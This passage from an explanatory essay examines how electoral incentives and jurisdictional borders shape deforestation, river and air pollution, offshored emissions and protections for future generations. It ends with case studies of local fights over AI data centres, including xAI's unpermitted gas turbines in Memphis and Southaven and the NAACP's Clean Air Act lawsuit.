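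A working paper of the same title, Sanford (2018), describes how this happened in Kenya. Before the first competitive election in 1992, President Daniel arap Moi opened protected forests to favoured groups of voters. The Mau reserve covers parts of three counties. In Nakuru, which either side could win, most of the forest became farmland. Most of the forest survived in Narok, which the opposition was sure to win, and in Bomet, which was safe for Moi's party. Another study of Kenya found heavy clearing in loyal districts too. A senior Kenyan official said in 1998 that there would be no forest left if an election were held every year.

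Both the published paper and its 2018 draft found that close elections increase forest loss, but the size of the global effect is doubtful. The published estimates are five to ten times the world's average rate of forest loss. The draft, which used different forest data and about half as many elections, found an increase of no more than 30 percent.

Other researchers have found a more complicated pattern. A study led by Joeri Morpurgo of Leiden University found more clearing in years without an election than in election years, but also found that close contests may drive deforestation (Mongabay, *Do elections spur deforestation*, 2023). Morpurgo and colleagues add that landowners may clear forest before a vote because they fear that a greener government will win. In that case, the election would speed up forest loss even if no politician handed out land. Böhmelt and Bernauer (2025), in *New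 Evidence Reveals Curvilinear Relationship Between Levels of Democracy and Deforestation*, point out that Sanford's argument concerns partial democracies and countries becoming democratic, so it may not hold in established democracies.

### Palm oil and mayors in Indonesia

Indonesia provides stronger evidence that elections cause some of the clearing, because historical accident set the dates of its local elections. When the dictator Suharto fell in 1998, the new government let the mayors he had appointed finish their five-year terms, which ended in different years. Districts therefore began choosing their own mayors at different times and have mostly voted on different cycles since.

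In *Palm oil and the politics of deforestation in Indonesia*, Cisneros, Kis-Katos and Nuryartono (2021) followed 397 forested districts from 2001 to 2016. They compared the year before each mayoral election with other years in the same district. They also measured how much each district stood to gain from palm oil by combining its soil suitability with changes in the world price.

Forest loss was about 4 percent higher in the year before an election, though this result is only weakly significant. It was 7 percent higher when a district's exposure to high palm oil prices was one standard deviation (a typical amount of variation) above average. When both conditions held, it was nearly 19 percent higher, compared with the roughly 11 percent expected from adding the two effects. A district that normally lost 1,000 hectares a year would lose almost 1,190, and about 75 of the extra hectares would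 come from the combination of a coming election and valuable land.

Mayors are probably trying to please campaign donors as well as voters. A company needs a district permit to start a plantation, and candidates need money because parties can ask them for contributions worth millions of dollars. Palm oil companies have financed campaigns in return for licences. The link between elections and deforestation was statistically clear only after 2005, when residents began to elect mayors directly. Until then, the district parliament had chosen them. Direct elections made mayors more accountable to voters, but may also have made them more dependent on campaign donors.

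### Fines that cost votes in Brazil

Politicians can also let people clear forest by not enforcing the law. In the Brazilian Amazon, a federal agency issues fines for illegal clearing and bans the use of the cleared land. In *The Political Logic of Persistent Deforestation*, Beramendi and Goncalves (2026) compared these penalties with the clearing satellites detected in each municipality and found that more clearing did not reliably bring more penalties. They look for a political explanation because Brazil has had strict laws and a capable agency since the early 2000s.

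They found that enforcement cost the governing party votes at the next election. The Workers' Party, which is committed to protecting the forest, responded by easing enforcement in municipalities that mattered most to its national vote and in those where high crop prices had made clearing more profitable. The government was lenient with its core supporters and stricter in areas that backed the opposition. This may help explain why studies of elections and forests disagree. If a government eases enforcement in some places and tightens it in others in the same year, total deforestation across the country may hardly change.

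In 2012, Brazil also passed a forest law that gave amnesty to owners of "small" properties who had illegally cleared protected land before 2008. In practice, the amnesty covered 90 percent of the rural properties in the area, according to *The Brazilian Amazon's Double Reversal of Fortune*. Such an amnesty also gives landowners reason to expect another.

Better control of public money doesn't necessarily protect forests. VoxDev, a website that summarises development research, mentions a study in which randomly assigned audits of local finances increased deforestation in election years. This may be because mayors who can no longer misuse the budget exploit the forest instead.

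### Governors who cannot stand again

If elections push politicians towards what voters want, the push should weaken when a politician can't run again. Many US states limit how many terms a governor may serve. In *How Elections Matter*, List and Sturm used these limits to compare environmental policy from 1960 to 2000 under governors who could seek re-election and those who could not.

In List and Sturm's model, most voters choose a governor on a leading issue such as public spending, but some care enough about the environment to change their vote over it. A governor who wants another term may move environmental policy toward what these voters want. List and Sturm found strong effects of this kind. While governors could still be re-elected, they spent more on the environment in states where environmental groups had many members and less in states where the groups had few.

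*Electoral Incentives and Firm Behavior* (2016) found that power plants spent less on controlling water pollution, and polluted more, when their state had a Democratic governor who could not run again, probably because these governors enforced the rules less strictly.

Term limits are an imperfect test because a governor in a final term has usually won at least one more election than a governor in a first term, and may be a more skilful politician or have different views. *How Do Electoral Incentives Affect Legislator Behavior* notes that studies of this kind, including List and Sturm's, cannot fully separate the effect of wanting re-election from the effect of who gets re-elected.

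### When votes protect a forest

The rule for a single project helps show why reserved seats and close elections can have opposite effects. Suppose a mine has a benefit of 100 and does damage of 300, all of it to 50 households that live off the forest. A council chair from one of these households bears a fiftieth of the damage (e = 0.02). If the chair is offered a twentieth of the benefit (b = 0.05), approving the mine would bring the chair 0.05 × 100 = 5 and lose the chair at least 0.02 × 300 = 6, so the chair refuses even without pressure from the neighbours. A chair from outside the forest who bears a thousandth of the damage would approve the mine unless the neighbours could impose a large enough penalty.

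If the mining company offers to pay for the chair's next campaign, b doubles to 0.1, the left side rises to 10, and exposure is no longer enough. The votes of the 50 households then have to make up the difference, which they can do only if the chair needs them. A close election makes both the company's money and the households' votes more valuable, so it can protect the forest only if the people who live off it have enough votes to affect the result.

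For the same reason, reserving a seat for a group does not guarantee that its holder will serve that group. Only members of the group may stand, but everyone in the constituency votes. In India, Scheduled Tribes make up 55 percent of the population in the average assembly constituency reserved for them. Scheduled Castes, another disadvantaged group with reserved seats, make up only 26 percent of theirs. Agarwal and colleagues cite research in which Scheduled Caste politicians could do little for their own group because they needed other groups' votes.

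An approaching election can also give villagers leverage, as in Zendepar, a village in Maharashtra where members of the Gond tribe gather tendu leaves and mahua flowers. In February 2012 they announced a boycott of the local elections to protest plans for iron ore mines. District officials then assured the Gonds in writing that no mining project in the area had received clearance, and they called off the boycott and voted.

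## People who bear the harm but cannot vote

The Gonds of Zendepar could bargain with their votes, but people in the next county downstream, in another country or in the next century have no vote to withhold from the official whose decision harms them. Much environmental damage reaches such people, because wind and rivers carry pollution across borders and carbon dioxide outlasts the people who release it.

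The rule for a single project shows how much a border can matter. In its first example (benefit 100, damage 300, p = 0.6, s = 0.05), the decision-maker refused the project. Suppose the wind carries four-fifths of the damage into a neighbouring state, where nobody can impose any penalty. Voters at home now suffer only 60 units of damage, and the right side falls from 9.3 to

0.001 × 300 + 0.6 × 0.05 × 60 = 2.1

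The left side is still 5, so the project goes ahead. It would go ahead even if every victim knew who was responsible, because raising p to 1 lifts the right side only to 3.3.

### Rivers near a border

Brazil's counties elect their mayors, and between 1980 and 2000 the number of counties grew from 3,991 to 5,507 as districts broke away to form new ones. Each split drew a border across rivers that already had monitoring stations, so people just downstream of a station could become another mayor's voters. In *Decentralization and Pollution Spillovers*, Lipscomb and Mobarak (2017) used these changes to test whether counties allow more pollution just upstream of where a river leaves the county.

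The study compared 5,989 quarterly readings from 372 pairs of stations, each pair on the same river. The readings measure biochemical oxygen demand, the oxygen that microbes use to break down waste in the water, which mostly reflects sewage. Pollution rose by 1.5 to 3 percent with each kilometre closer to the point where the river left the county. Each extra border between two stations added about 3 percent. A typical county split put one new border between a station and the next one downstream, and cut the distance to the exit point from 6 kilometres to 3. Together these changes raised pollution by about 9 percent, enough to make water of average quality nearly unfit for recreation.

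Mayors can influence where sewage enters a river because counties decide whether settlements without sewers may grow along its banks. Satellite images show that night-time lights grew faster in the parts of a county nearest to where the river leaves it, though the difference is tiny. Soil erosion, which mayors can hardly shift towards a border, showed no such pattern.

Fast-growing districts may be more likely to split, and growth increases sewage whether or not a district splits. To test this, Lipscomb and Mobarak repeated the analysis as if each split had happened some years earlier. Distance to the imaginary border made no difference to pollution. Each extra imaginary crossing was still associated with about 2 percent more pollution, but this estimate is too imprecise to distinguish from either zero or the 3 percent they found for real borders. The evidence on distance is therefore more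 convincing than the evidence on the number of borders.

Brazil has since encouraged upstream and downstream counties to negotiate through river basin committees. Where a committee existed, pollution rose by only 0.3 percent per kilometre towards the border, compared with 2.1 percent elsewhere. However, only 339 readings from 23 stations come from places with a committee. Lipscomb and Mobarak also write that this rise disappears where neighbouring mayors belong to the same party, but their published coefficients imply a rise of about 2.9 percent per kilometre in those places and 3.0 percent in the others.

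American states behave similarly. Some enforce the federal Clean Water Act themselves, and Sigman (2005), in *Transboundary Spillovers and Decentralization of Environmental Policies*, estimated that these states' neglect of their neighbours made water quality 4 percent worse.

China's provincial leaders answer to the central government instead of voters, and they neglected their neighbours too. *Pollution Control Effort at China's River Borders* (Kahn, Li and Zhao, 2013) cites research that found about 30 percent more water-polluting production in a province's most downstream county. The published version of Kahn, Li and Zhao's own study covers 499 river stations, about 100 of them at provincial borders, according to the American Economic Association's *Why does water pollution get worse at political boundaries?* (2015). Before 2006, chemical oxygen demand, another measure of organic waste,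 averaged 12.6 milligrams per litre at the border stations, about 70 percent more than inside the provinces.

The central government then made promotion depend partly on reducing this one measure, both at the border and inside the province. It also allowed downstream provinces to report upstream ones. By 2010, levels at border stations had fallen by about 2 milligrams more than levels elsewhere, enough to close nearly two-fifths of the gap.

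This figure probably overstates how much the new targets helped neighbours. Border stations started higher, so they would have dropped by more milligrams even if every station had improved by the same percentage. In the 2013 draft's data, the average for all stations fell about 27 percent from 2004–05 to 2006–10. A fall of that size everywhere would account for about 1.4 of the 2 milligrams. The draft also found no faster improvement at the borders in biochemical oxygen demand, which is odd if factories there were releasing less organic waste.

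Other findings suggest that leaders did respond. New paper mills, the largest industrial source of this pollution, opened farther from the border stations after 2006 but no farther from stations inside the provinces. The improvement was greater where provincial leaders were young enough to expect another promotion. Mercury and phenol pollution, which is more dangerous to health, did not improve at the borders. Leaders gained nothing by reducing it for people downstream, because the central government hadn't set targets for either pollutant.

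### Smoke that blows away

In 1907 Georgia persuaded the US Supreme Court that copper smelters across the border in Tennessee threatened its forests, orchards and residents' health. In *How states make their own air pollution somebody else's problem*, Monogan, Konisky and Woods (2017) tested whether air polluters still cluster where the wind will carry their emissions out of the state. They compared the locations of 16,211 major air polluters and 20,536 sites that generate hazardous solid waste. Both kinds of site need roads, water and workers, but the wind doesn't carry solid waste away.

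The odds that a site was an air polluter rather than a waste site were 22.4 percent lower at the point farthest from a state's downwind border than at the border. If air polluters made up 44 of every 100 sites at the border, as they did in the whole sample, they would make up about 38 of every 100 at the farthest point. This difference was larger for plants with highly toxic emissions.

*Gone with the Wind* (Monogan, Konisky and Woods, 2016) also found that the pattern was weaker in states with strong environmental programmes and stronger in those that used incentives to attract heavy industry. It was also stronger in states with many environmental groups. Some firms may therefore have moved to the edge of the state to avoid opponents at home. If so, active citizens protected themselves partly by shifting pollution onto their neighbours. The study can't separate the choices of firms from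 those of state governments.

Power plants are harder to study because they need cooling water and many borders follow rivers. Morehouse and Rubin (2021) found in an early draft, *Do polluters use borders and wind to strategically locate?*, that 57 percent of US coal-fired generating units were within 5 kilometres of a county border. Since the need for water doesn't explain a preference for places where the wind blows out of the county, they compared how much of each plant's home county or state lay downwind of it with how much lay upwind. Coal plants tended to have less of their home territory downwind than upwind, but gas plants, which pollute less, did not. Morehouse and Rubin (2026), in *Downwind and Out*, estimate that within six hours half of coal plants' emissions leave the state and 99 percent leave the county.

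The companies that built these plants may have been avoiding regulators as well as voters. If smoke drifts into the next county, the monitors there record it, and that county may have to restrict its own industry for breaking national standards. The Clean Air Act forbids polluters in one state from contributing significantly to violations of those standards in another, and a 2011 federal rule set limits for power plants in 27 states. The draft found that the Act had little effect on where companies put coal plants. In 2019, New York and five other states were still suing the federal government over ozone from upwind states.

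Cities can have the same problem on a smaller scale. Hatfield and Kosec, in *Local Environmental Quality and Inter-jurisdictional Spillovers*, found worse air in US metropolitan areas with more local governments. They used topography to predict how many governments an area would have. This method works only if the landscape doesn't affect the air in other ways, which is a strong assumption because valleys can trap smog.

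The clearest evidence on wind comes from northern India and Pakistan, where farmers burn crop stubble to clear their fields for the next planting. Both countries ban the practice, but it causes 40 to 60 percent of the region's air pollution during the winter harvest season. Dipoppa and Gulzar, in *Strengthening bureaucrat incentives can curb crop burning and save lives*, combined satellite records of fires in 207 districts from 2012 to 2022 with wind data. They looked at how the number of fires in a small area changed when the wind shifted and smoke that had been drifting into a neighbouring district polluted the home district instead.

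*Government interventions can reduce deadly air pollution in South Asia, study finds* (Brown University, 2024) reports that crop fires fell by 14.5 percent when the smoke would pollute the official's own district and rose by 15 percent when it was most likely to reach a neighbouring one. *Bureaucrat Incentives Reduce Crop Burning and Child Mortality in South Asia* (Pavlak, 2024) puts the fall at 10 to 13 percent and reports an effect five times as large at the India-Pakistan border. After officials punished farmers, for example with fines, burning dropped by a further 13 percent, which suggests that officials could have prevented more fires if they had wanted to.

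Dipoppa and Gulzar estimate that if officials always acted as they do when the smoke affects their own district, 1.8 to 2.7 fewer children would die per 1,000, a drop of roughly 5 percent in child deaths. This estimate assumes that fewer recorded fires mean less smoke. Shaastra's *No smoke without fire* reports that ground monitors in northern India recorded heavy smoke in 2024 while satellites showed a sharp drop in fires. A computer model matched the readings better when researchers assumed that burning peaked at 6.30 p.m. instead of in the afternoon. If farmers respond to a crackdown by burning at hours when satellites miss it, the true fall in smoke is smaller than 14.5 percent.

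Nobody has authority over fires on both sides of the border between India and Pakistan. The Tribune, an Indian newspaper, reports that authorities in Lahore, Pakistan, blamed Indian farmers for the city's worst air on record. A year later, an air-quality official in Delhi said of fires in Pakistan, "we have no control over events outside our geographical boundary".

### Votes or information?

Distance alone could explain these results, even if votes had no effect. A mayor hears less about dead fish 50 kilometres downstream than about dead fish in town, and the people downstream may not know who released the sewage. If missing information were the whole problem, better monitoring would solve it without giving outsiders a say.

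The Brazilian evidence counts against this explanation. Pollution rose after borders were redrawn and people living downstream became another mayor's voters, even though the upstream mayor could see as much of the damage as before. The test is imperfect, because people may stop complaining to their old mayor when they get a new one.

China's central government was already measuring pollution at provincial borders before 2006. Leaders responded when their careers began to depend on one of the measurements. Similarly, in the experiment by Buntaine and colleagues, regulators already had the emissions data, and public posts worked by adding pressure.

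Crop burning is a less clean test because several things change when the wind turns. Officials breathe the smoke themselves, hear more complaints and may get the blame from their superiors, so e, p and s in the rule may all rise together. Ignorance seems the weakest explanation, since the fires return every year and are visible from the road. The study can't show whether officials act mainly to protect their own lungs or their careers. The officials are also appointed administrators, so voters can pressure them only through complaints and the politicians above them.

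Information still matters when it reaches someone with power over the polluter. The University of Chicago's *Using Political Incentives to Fight Pollution is Costly and Inefficient* describes how Chinese officials enforced water rules strictly on firms that the central government tracked and left other firms alone. A pollution monitor at a border can help people downstream if a court or a national government acts on its readings, but it probably won't if only the upstream mayor sees them.

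A government can therefore treat its voters well and still neglect everyone else. Most of the measured effects are modest, though, and accountable governments sometimes accept courts or treaties that protect people beyond their borders. The results don't favour autocracy either, since Chinese provinces also let pollution build up where it would flow into the next province.

### Pollution moved abroad

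Countries can also move pollution abroad by importing goods they used to make. If a steelworks in Germany closes and German builders buy the same steel from China, German emissions fall and Chinese emissions rise. As the comparison between countries showed, this partly explains why rich democracies have lower emissions at home.

Bernauer and colleagues used trade data for 161 countries from 1990 to 2015 to estimate how much greenhouse gas other countries release in making each country's imports. Among countries of similar population and income, a country near the top of the electoral democracy index (0.86) caused about 18,000 tonnes more of these emissions a year in the average trading partner than a country near the bottom (0.22).

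They then asked whether countries that offshored more had lower emissions at home. Among the more democratic countries, those with high offshoring emitted about 1.75 tonnes less per person than those with low offshoring. Among the less democratic ones, the difference was about 0.75 tonnes. Bernauer and colleagues suggest two reasons for this. Voters press for strict rules at home, which drive polluting industries away, and free trade lets the same voters keep buying the products. A government that allows both can please its voters as residents and as shoppers, while people who live near the relocated factories abroad can't vote in its elections.

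These are correlations, and the main results come from comparing countries. A country that specialises in banking and software will import its steel and have low emissions even if no steelworks ever left. The results also held when Bernauer and colleagues looked at changes within countries, which makes specialisation a less likely explanation but doesn't show that strict rules caused factories to move.

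The study measures greenhouse gases, which do the same damage wherever a factory releases them. Moving a factory therefore affects the climate only if the new one emits more or less than the old one. Suppose a steelworks that emits 100 units closes in a country with efficient furnaces, and its replacement abroad emits 150. The first country reports a cut of 100, but the world's emissions rise by 50. Soot and waste water harm people near the factory, so moving it shifts that harm to its new neighbours.

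Those new neighbours may be able to vote themselves. Bernauer et al. studied 141 countries outside the OECD. They argue that in an autocracy most of the profits from polluting exports go to a small elite while everyone shares the pollution, and that democracy gives more of the people who breathe that pollution a say. Looking at changes within each country, they found that a rise in exports of one percentage point of GDP was associated with about 0.1 percent more carbon dioxide per person in a complete autocracy, and almost no change in a complete democracy.

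Democracy didn't lower emissions everywhere in this study, and in countries that exported very little, more democracy went with slightly higher emissions. The protection is also limited to each country's own territory. A dirty factory that a democracy turns away may move to a neighboring autocracy, and a study that treats each country separately can't detect the move. Voters in a poor country can influence what their own government permits, but they have no vote in the countries whose shoppers buy the goods made there.

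### People not yet born

Smog is a comparatively easy problem for a democracy to solve. Soot falls or washes out of the air within days or weeks, so a city that fits filters to its power stations gets cleaner air almost at once. Many of the people who pay for the filters breathe that air, and they can vote to re-elect the mayor.

Carbon dioxide builds up in the atmosphere, and some of what people release today will still be there in a thousand years. It also spreads around the world. Take a country that suffers 1 percent of the world's climate damage, and suppose that a quarter of the damage from this year's emissions occurs while its present voters are alive. Those voters bear 0.25 percent of the damage. They would pay the full cost of a measure that prevents $100 of harm and get back 25 cents. (The numbers are invented, but they would be small for most countries.)

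Climate change is further evidence on whether information or votes matter more. Scientists have publicised the danger for decades, so p in the rule is high for the general threat, even though nobody can predict the damage to a particular town in 2150. But people who aren't born yet cannot penalise today's decision-makers, however much those decision-makers know.

Living voters still protect future people to some extent. Many care about their grandchildren or about strangers, and closing a coal plant also removes soot that harms voters now. But the living decide how much weight later generations get, and those generations can't argue for more. Economists usually count future damage at less than its full value. At a discount rate of 3 percent a year, $100 of damage a century from now counts as about $5 today. At 1 percent, it counts as about $37.

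### The Welsh Future Generations Commissioner

Wales has tried to represent people who are not yet born by appointing someone to speak for them. The Well-being of Future Generations (Wales) Act 2015 requires the Welsh government, local councils, health boards and other public bodies to consider the long-term effects of their decisions. It also created a Future Generations Commissioner, whom Welsh ministers appoint for seven years. The commissioner advises public bodies, monitors their progress and can formally review how a body is protecting the interests of future generations. The body must follow the review's recommendations unless it has a good reason not to or chooses another way to meet its duty. The commissioner can't veto projects or impose fines.

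The best-known test was a plan for a new stretch of the M4 motorway across the Gwent Levels, a wetland near Newport. The first commissioner, Sophie Howe, argued against the road at the public inquiry. The planning inspector recommended building it, but in June 2019 the first minister, Mark Drakeford, cancelled it because of its cost and the damage to the wetland. He said that either reason would have been enough. As with the Soviet plan to turn the rivers south, cost and environmental damage were both reasons to cancel, so it is hard to say how much the commissioner influenced the decision. Howe's arguments at least made it easier for a government worried about the money to refuse.

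The commissioner relies mainly on publicity, which works best on politicians who already want to look responsible. A council that doesn't mind criticism can explain why it disagrees and carry on. The courts have not helped much either. When campaigners invoked the Act to stop a council from closing a secondary school, a High Court judge refused to let the challenge proceed, treating the Act's duty as a broad aspiration that individuals can't enforce.

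The commissioner also has to guess what future people would want. Supporters of the motorway could argue that it would bring jobs for their grandchildren, and Howe could reply that the grandchildren would prefer the wetland. The commissioner is not accountable to future people, because they can't settle the argument or dismiss a commissioner who gets it wrong.

More power for bodies that represent future generations might not last, because living politicians can take it away. In 2001 Israel's parliament set up a commission for future generations that had the right to demand information and comment on bills, but let it lapse in 2006. Hungary appointed a commissioner in 2008 who could investigate polluters and intervene in court cases. In 2012 a new law reduced the post to a deputy of the general ombudsman.

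## Data centres and the communities around them

A data centre is a building full of computers, and the largest ones for AI each use as much electricity as a city. Neighbours complain about power bills, water use, noise and, where a centre runs its own gas turbines, air pollution. They can comment on permits, vote, sue and talk to reporters, which people who aren't born yet can't do. Their disputes test whether affected people can still influence the companies building AI. People run the companies, agencies and courts involved, so the outcomes aren't evidence of how AI-run institutions would behave.

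### xAI's turbines in Memphis

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company and now part of SpaceX, opened a data centre called Colossus in south-west Memphis, Tennessee, in 2024. To get power quickly, it brought in gas turbines without an air permit. Satellite images showed 35 of them at the peak, according to *xAI Colossus Memphis*, an anonymous collection of annotated documents from the dispute. Gas turbines release nitrogen oxides, which irritate the lungs and help to form smog. The Memphis area was already failing to meet federal smog standards.

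The county health department received more than 1,000 public comments on xAI's project. On 2 July 2025 it granted a permit for 15 permanent turbines (Hardiman, 2025, *Despite community concern, xAI gets air-emissions permit*). xAI promised emission controls that would make the plant the cleanest of its kind in the country. Two weeks later the NAACP, a civil rights organisation, and Young, Gifted & Green, a Memphis environmental group, appealed the permit to the county's air pollution board.

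The board heard the appeal that December, in a seven-hour meeting that hundreds attended, according to the Tri-State Defender. The Memphis Flyer reports that no member of the public had asked to speak for xAI, so the chairman called on speakers the company had suggested. xAI's lawyers said the air had improved since the turbines arrived and cited a city study that found no dangerous pollutants in three neighbourhoods. This is weak evidence about smog, which often forms well downwind and depends heavily on the weather. The health department's lawyers said the EPA had told them that temporary turbines needed no permit.

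The board dismissed the appeal by six votes to one. xAI had said the temporary turbines were gone, and the board never decided whether they had been legal.

### Across the state line in Mississippi

By then xAI was doing much the same thing in Southaven, Mississippi. In July 2025 a subsidiary bought a site there, about a mile from Colossus 2, xAI's second data centre, which is across the border in Tennessee. On 25 July xAI told Mississippi's environmental regulator that it planned to install temporary turbines. Four days later the regulator replied in a two-paragraph letter that the turbines needed no permit because each would sit on a trailer and stay for less than 12 months.

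NAACP's *Brief in Support of Plaintiffs’ Motion for a Preliminary Injunction* (2026) describes how the plant grew. The Southaven figures in the table come from that brief, and the Memphis figures come from the anonymous collection. "Potential" emissions are the most a plant could release in a year, given its equipment and permit.

| Turbines | Number | Air permit | Potential nitrogen oxides (tons a year) |
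|---|---|---|---|
| Memphis, temporary, at the peak | 35 | None | 1,000–2,100 |
| Memphis, permanent | 15 | July 2025 | 87 |
| Southaven, temporary, December 2025 | 27 | None | 1,733 |
| Southaven, temporary, April 2026 | 33 | None | 2,508 |
| Southaven, permanent | 41 | March 2026 | 425 |

The temporary fleet had grown to 69 turbines by July 2026, according to *SpaceXAI to remove 69 temporary turbines at Southaven facility by 2027* (Nguyen, 2026). In October the NAACP's lawyers put its potential emissions at more than 5,000 tons a year (Earthjustice, *Judge throws out U.S. DOJ attempt to deny communities' day in court*, 2026). Actual emissions may have been much lower. The brief calls the plant by far the largest industrial source of nitrogen oxides in the Memphis area, but it compares the plant's potential emissions with the 743 tons that the next largest source actually released.

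In early 2026 the news organisation Floodlight flew a drone over Southaven and filmed turbines running without permits, as Simon (2026) reported in *Drone Footage Shows Musk's AI Power Plant Flouting Clean Air Regulations*. Residents also objected to the permanent plant, and the state's permit board received a 1,600-page document of public opposition a few days before it voted. The board met on 10 March, an election day, nearly three hours' drive from Southaven, and approved all 41 turbines, according to a statement by the NAACP (2026). The NAACP also said that officials later admitted they had set the timetable to suit xAI's schedule.

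The permanent turbines would have about a sixth of the potential emissions of the fleet on site in April. Opponents still appealed the permit, arguing that it relied on xAI's flawed modelling and that, because smog in the area exceeded legal limits, the state should have made xAI pay for cuts at other polluters. Even xAI's modelling predicted effects above the regulators' threshold of significance as far as 20 kilometres away.

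Much of that area is in Tennessee, where residents have no vote in Mississippi. This often happens with plants near state borders. LaTricea Adams, who runs Young, Gifted & Green, said Memphis "was never given a seat at the table". In November 2026 the board held a two-day hearing on the appeal and upheld its decision (Ireland, 2026, *Mississippi Permit Board Affirms Past Ruling Allowing SpaceX's Turbines in Southaven*).

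### The NAACP's lawsuit

The Clean Air Act lets citizens sue polluters when regulators don't act. On 14 April 2026 the NAACP used it to sue xAI over the temporary turbines. The NAACP asked a federal court to shut them down until they had permits and pollution controls, and to impose fines of up to $124,426 a day for each violation. At the maximum rate, a year-long violation would cost about $45 million, paid to the US Treasury. A data centre of this size costs billions of dollars, so an order to switch off the turbines would probably worry the company far more than a fine.

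In June the federal government asked the court to dismiss the case. The Department of Justice's *The United States’ Motion for Intervention and Dismissal* (2026) called the availability of Grok, xAI's chatbot, "a matter of paramount national security". It said the military used a version of Grok to help strike 2,000 targets in four days. It also cited the president's policy of American dominance in AI and Mississippi's warning that a shutdown would disrupt the state's economy. *EPA joins DOJ’s legal defense of Musk’s xAI* (Kanu and Wittenberg, 2026) reports that the EPA's administrator then backed the request.

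The government didn't ask the judge to weigh these reasons. It argued that enforcing federal law is the executive's job, that citizens may only fill gaps in its enforcement, and that it could therefore end the case without the NAACP's agreement. This argument has some merit, since a private group doesn't have to answer for the military or economic effects of winning. But it would also let a government protect any polluter it favoured. Nearly every major federal environmental law allows citizens to sue, as the law firm Greenberg Traurig points out, so the effects could extend far beyond xAI.

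Judge Debra Brown rejected the government's request on 19 October and xAI's request to dismiss the case on 30 October. Stan (2026), in *xAI loses bid to dismiss NAACP lawsuit over Mississippi gas turbines*, reports that Brown accepted that the state had told xAI it needed no permits, but held that the state's opinion didn't bind the court and that the turbines were not exempt "mobile sources" under federal rules. She also held that citizens who sue over harm to themselves are not taking over the executive's job.

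Neither ruling ordered xAI to turn anything off. On 31 July the company had announced an agreement with the state to remove all 69 temporary turbines, which it said would take a year (Campbell, 2026, *SpaceXAI says it will take a year to fully remove unpermitted gas*). Construction had begun almost exactly a year earlier, so the 12 months on which the state had based its exemption were running out for the first turbines. The lawsuit may have sped up the turbines' removal, but xAI had already planned to replace them with permanent ones.

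Residents have since filed a proposed class action over the plant's noise. In November the state alleged that the company had also started building its Southaven data centre without water permits, and it could be fined up to $6.1 million, according to Daily Press' *SpaceXAI started Southaven data center construction without water permits, Mississippi alleges* (2026).

In this case, p in the single-project rule was close to 1 because satellites, drones and neighbours all recorded the turbines, but the penalty s was weak. Objectors lost all four state and county decisions on the permanent turbines, two in each state. They have done better in federal court, but turbines had been running in Southaven for about a year by the time the judge ruled.

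### Local opposition elsewhere

Opponents in many other places have stopped data centres altogether, usually before construction began. Data Center Watch, a project of the AI security company 10a Labs, tracks disputes through news reports, public records and court filings. It found that local opposition helped block or delay about $98 billion of planned US projects between late March and June 2025. Heatmap Pro, a research service that tracks local resistance to energy and data centre projects, counted at least 25 US data centres that developers cancelled in 2025 after local opposition, about four times as many as in 2024.

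Both counts need some caution, because developers often announce more than they build and a few enormous projects can dominate a total in dollars. A delay may set a developer back only a few months. A company that cancels after a protest may have done so mainly because it lost a customer or couldn't get electricity. Still, a fourfold rise in cancellations suggests that opposition has become a serious obstacle.

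Local opposition can also change a project without stopping it. In August 2025 the city council of Tucson, Arizona, unanimously refused to annex the site of a large data centre known as Project Blue, after residents complained about how much water it would use in a desert. The developer then pursued the project outside the city limits, with a design that used far less water for cooling.

In the same month a Virginia judge voided the rezoning for the Digital Gateway, a plan for one of the world's largest groups of data centres, because the county had not given the public proper notice before the hearing. St Charles, Missouri, passed a one-year moratorium on data centres that August after protests over a secretive proposal near its drinking water wells.

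The strongest sign of public opposition came in the November 2026 elections. CNBC counted 41 local measures to restrict data centres, in 10 states, according to Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026). Voters sided against data centres in 40 of them, as Williams (2026) reports in *Voters Reject Data Centers In 40 Of 41 Ballot Measures*. Some of these votes imposed bans or moratoria. In *How Data Center Opponents Won the Election*, Gearino (2026) calls Ohio the epicentre of the movement against data centres.

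These 41 places are not a random sample, because a measure usually reaches the ballot when people nearby already oppose a project strongly enough to organise. The results therefore can't show how people in other towns would have voted. Opponents could still have lost many of these votes, as campaigns against popular employers often do.

Pollution was only one of the issues. *Data centers were on the ballot, and voters sent unmistakable message* (Betz, 2026) mentions electricity costs, land use and local control, while *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (Mahoney, 2026) describes anger over both pollution and bills. Higher electricity bills affect every household in an area, including those too far from the turbines to smell them, which may help explain why opponents won so many votes.

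Data centres also came up in statewide races. In Texas, the winning candidate for the Senate had called for ending the state's sales tax exemption for data centres, and the winning candidate for governor had called for a moratorium until the legislature could act. *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost* (Ruddock, 2026) cites an estimate that the exemption costs nearly $3.3 billion. But voters choose candidates for many reasons, so these victories are much weaker evidence of voters' views on data centres than the local measures.

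A local ban may also just send the project to a town whose residents are less organised. xAI expanded into Mississippi while opponents were challenging it in Memphis, though the documents don't show that it did so to avoid them.

### Measures that limit local influence

The US federal government has tried to get data centres built faster. In July 2025 President Trump signed an order covering projects that need more than 100 megawatts of new power or involve at least $500 million of investment. It directed agencies to look for ways to exempt these projects from detailed environmental review, in which the public can usually comment. A federal grant or loan that covers less than half of a project's cost would normally no longer trigger a review. Many data centres stand on private land and use no federal money, so they never needed such a review. The order matters most for projects that use federal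 land or need federal permits.

Changes to air permit rules could affect more neighbourhoods. In September 2025 the EPA announced plans to let companies start building the parts of a plant that don't emit pollution before they have an air permit. This would save time, but officials might find it harder to refuse a permit once a company has spent heavily on construction.

In January 2026 the EPA (2026) also created a category in its emission standards for temporary turbines, which can stay in place for up to 24 months, according to the agency's fact sheet. The EPA suggested that it might later treat portable turbines as "nonroad engines", the legal category that covers machines such as bulldozers. According to the law firm Clark Hill, this would exempt them from the permits that new plants need before construction. The exemption isn't available yet, because the EPA would first have to write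 emission standards for such turbines, according to Trinity Consultants' *EPA Finalizes NSPS KKKKa*. If it does so, companies could legally do much of what the NAACP is suing xAI for.

Some states have limited local control directly. A 2025 West Virginia law stops counties and towns from applying their zoning and noise rules to large data centres that the state has certified, and gives the state most of the property tax from them. A county can therefore have to accept a data centre's noise while receiving less than a third of the tax. In contrast, a December 2025 presidential order targeting state AI laws largely left state and local rules on data centres alone. It recommended that Congress override many state AI laws, but excluded data centre infrastructure, apart from general permitting reforms.

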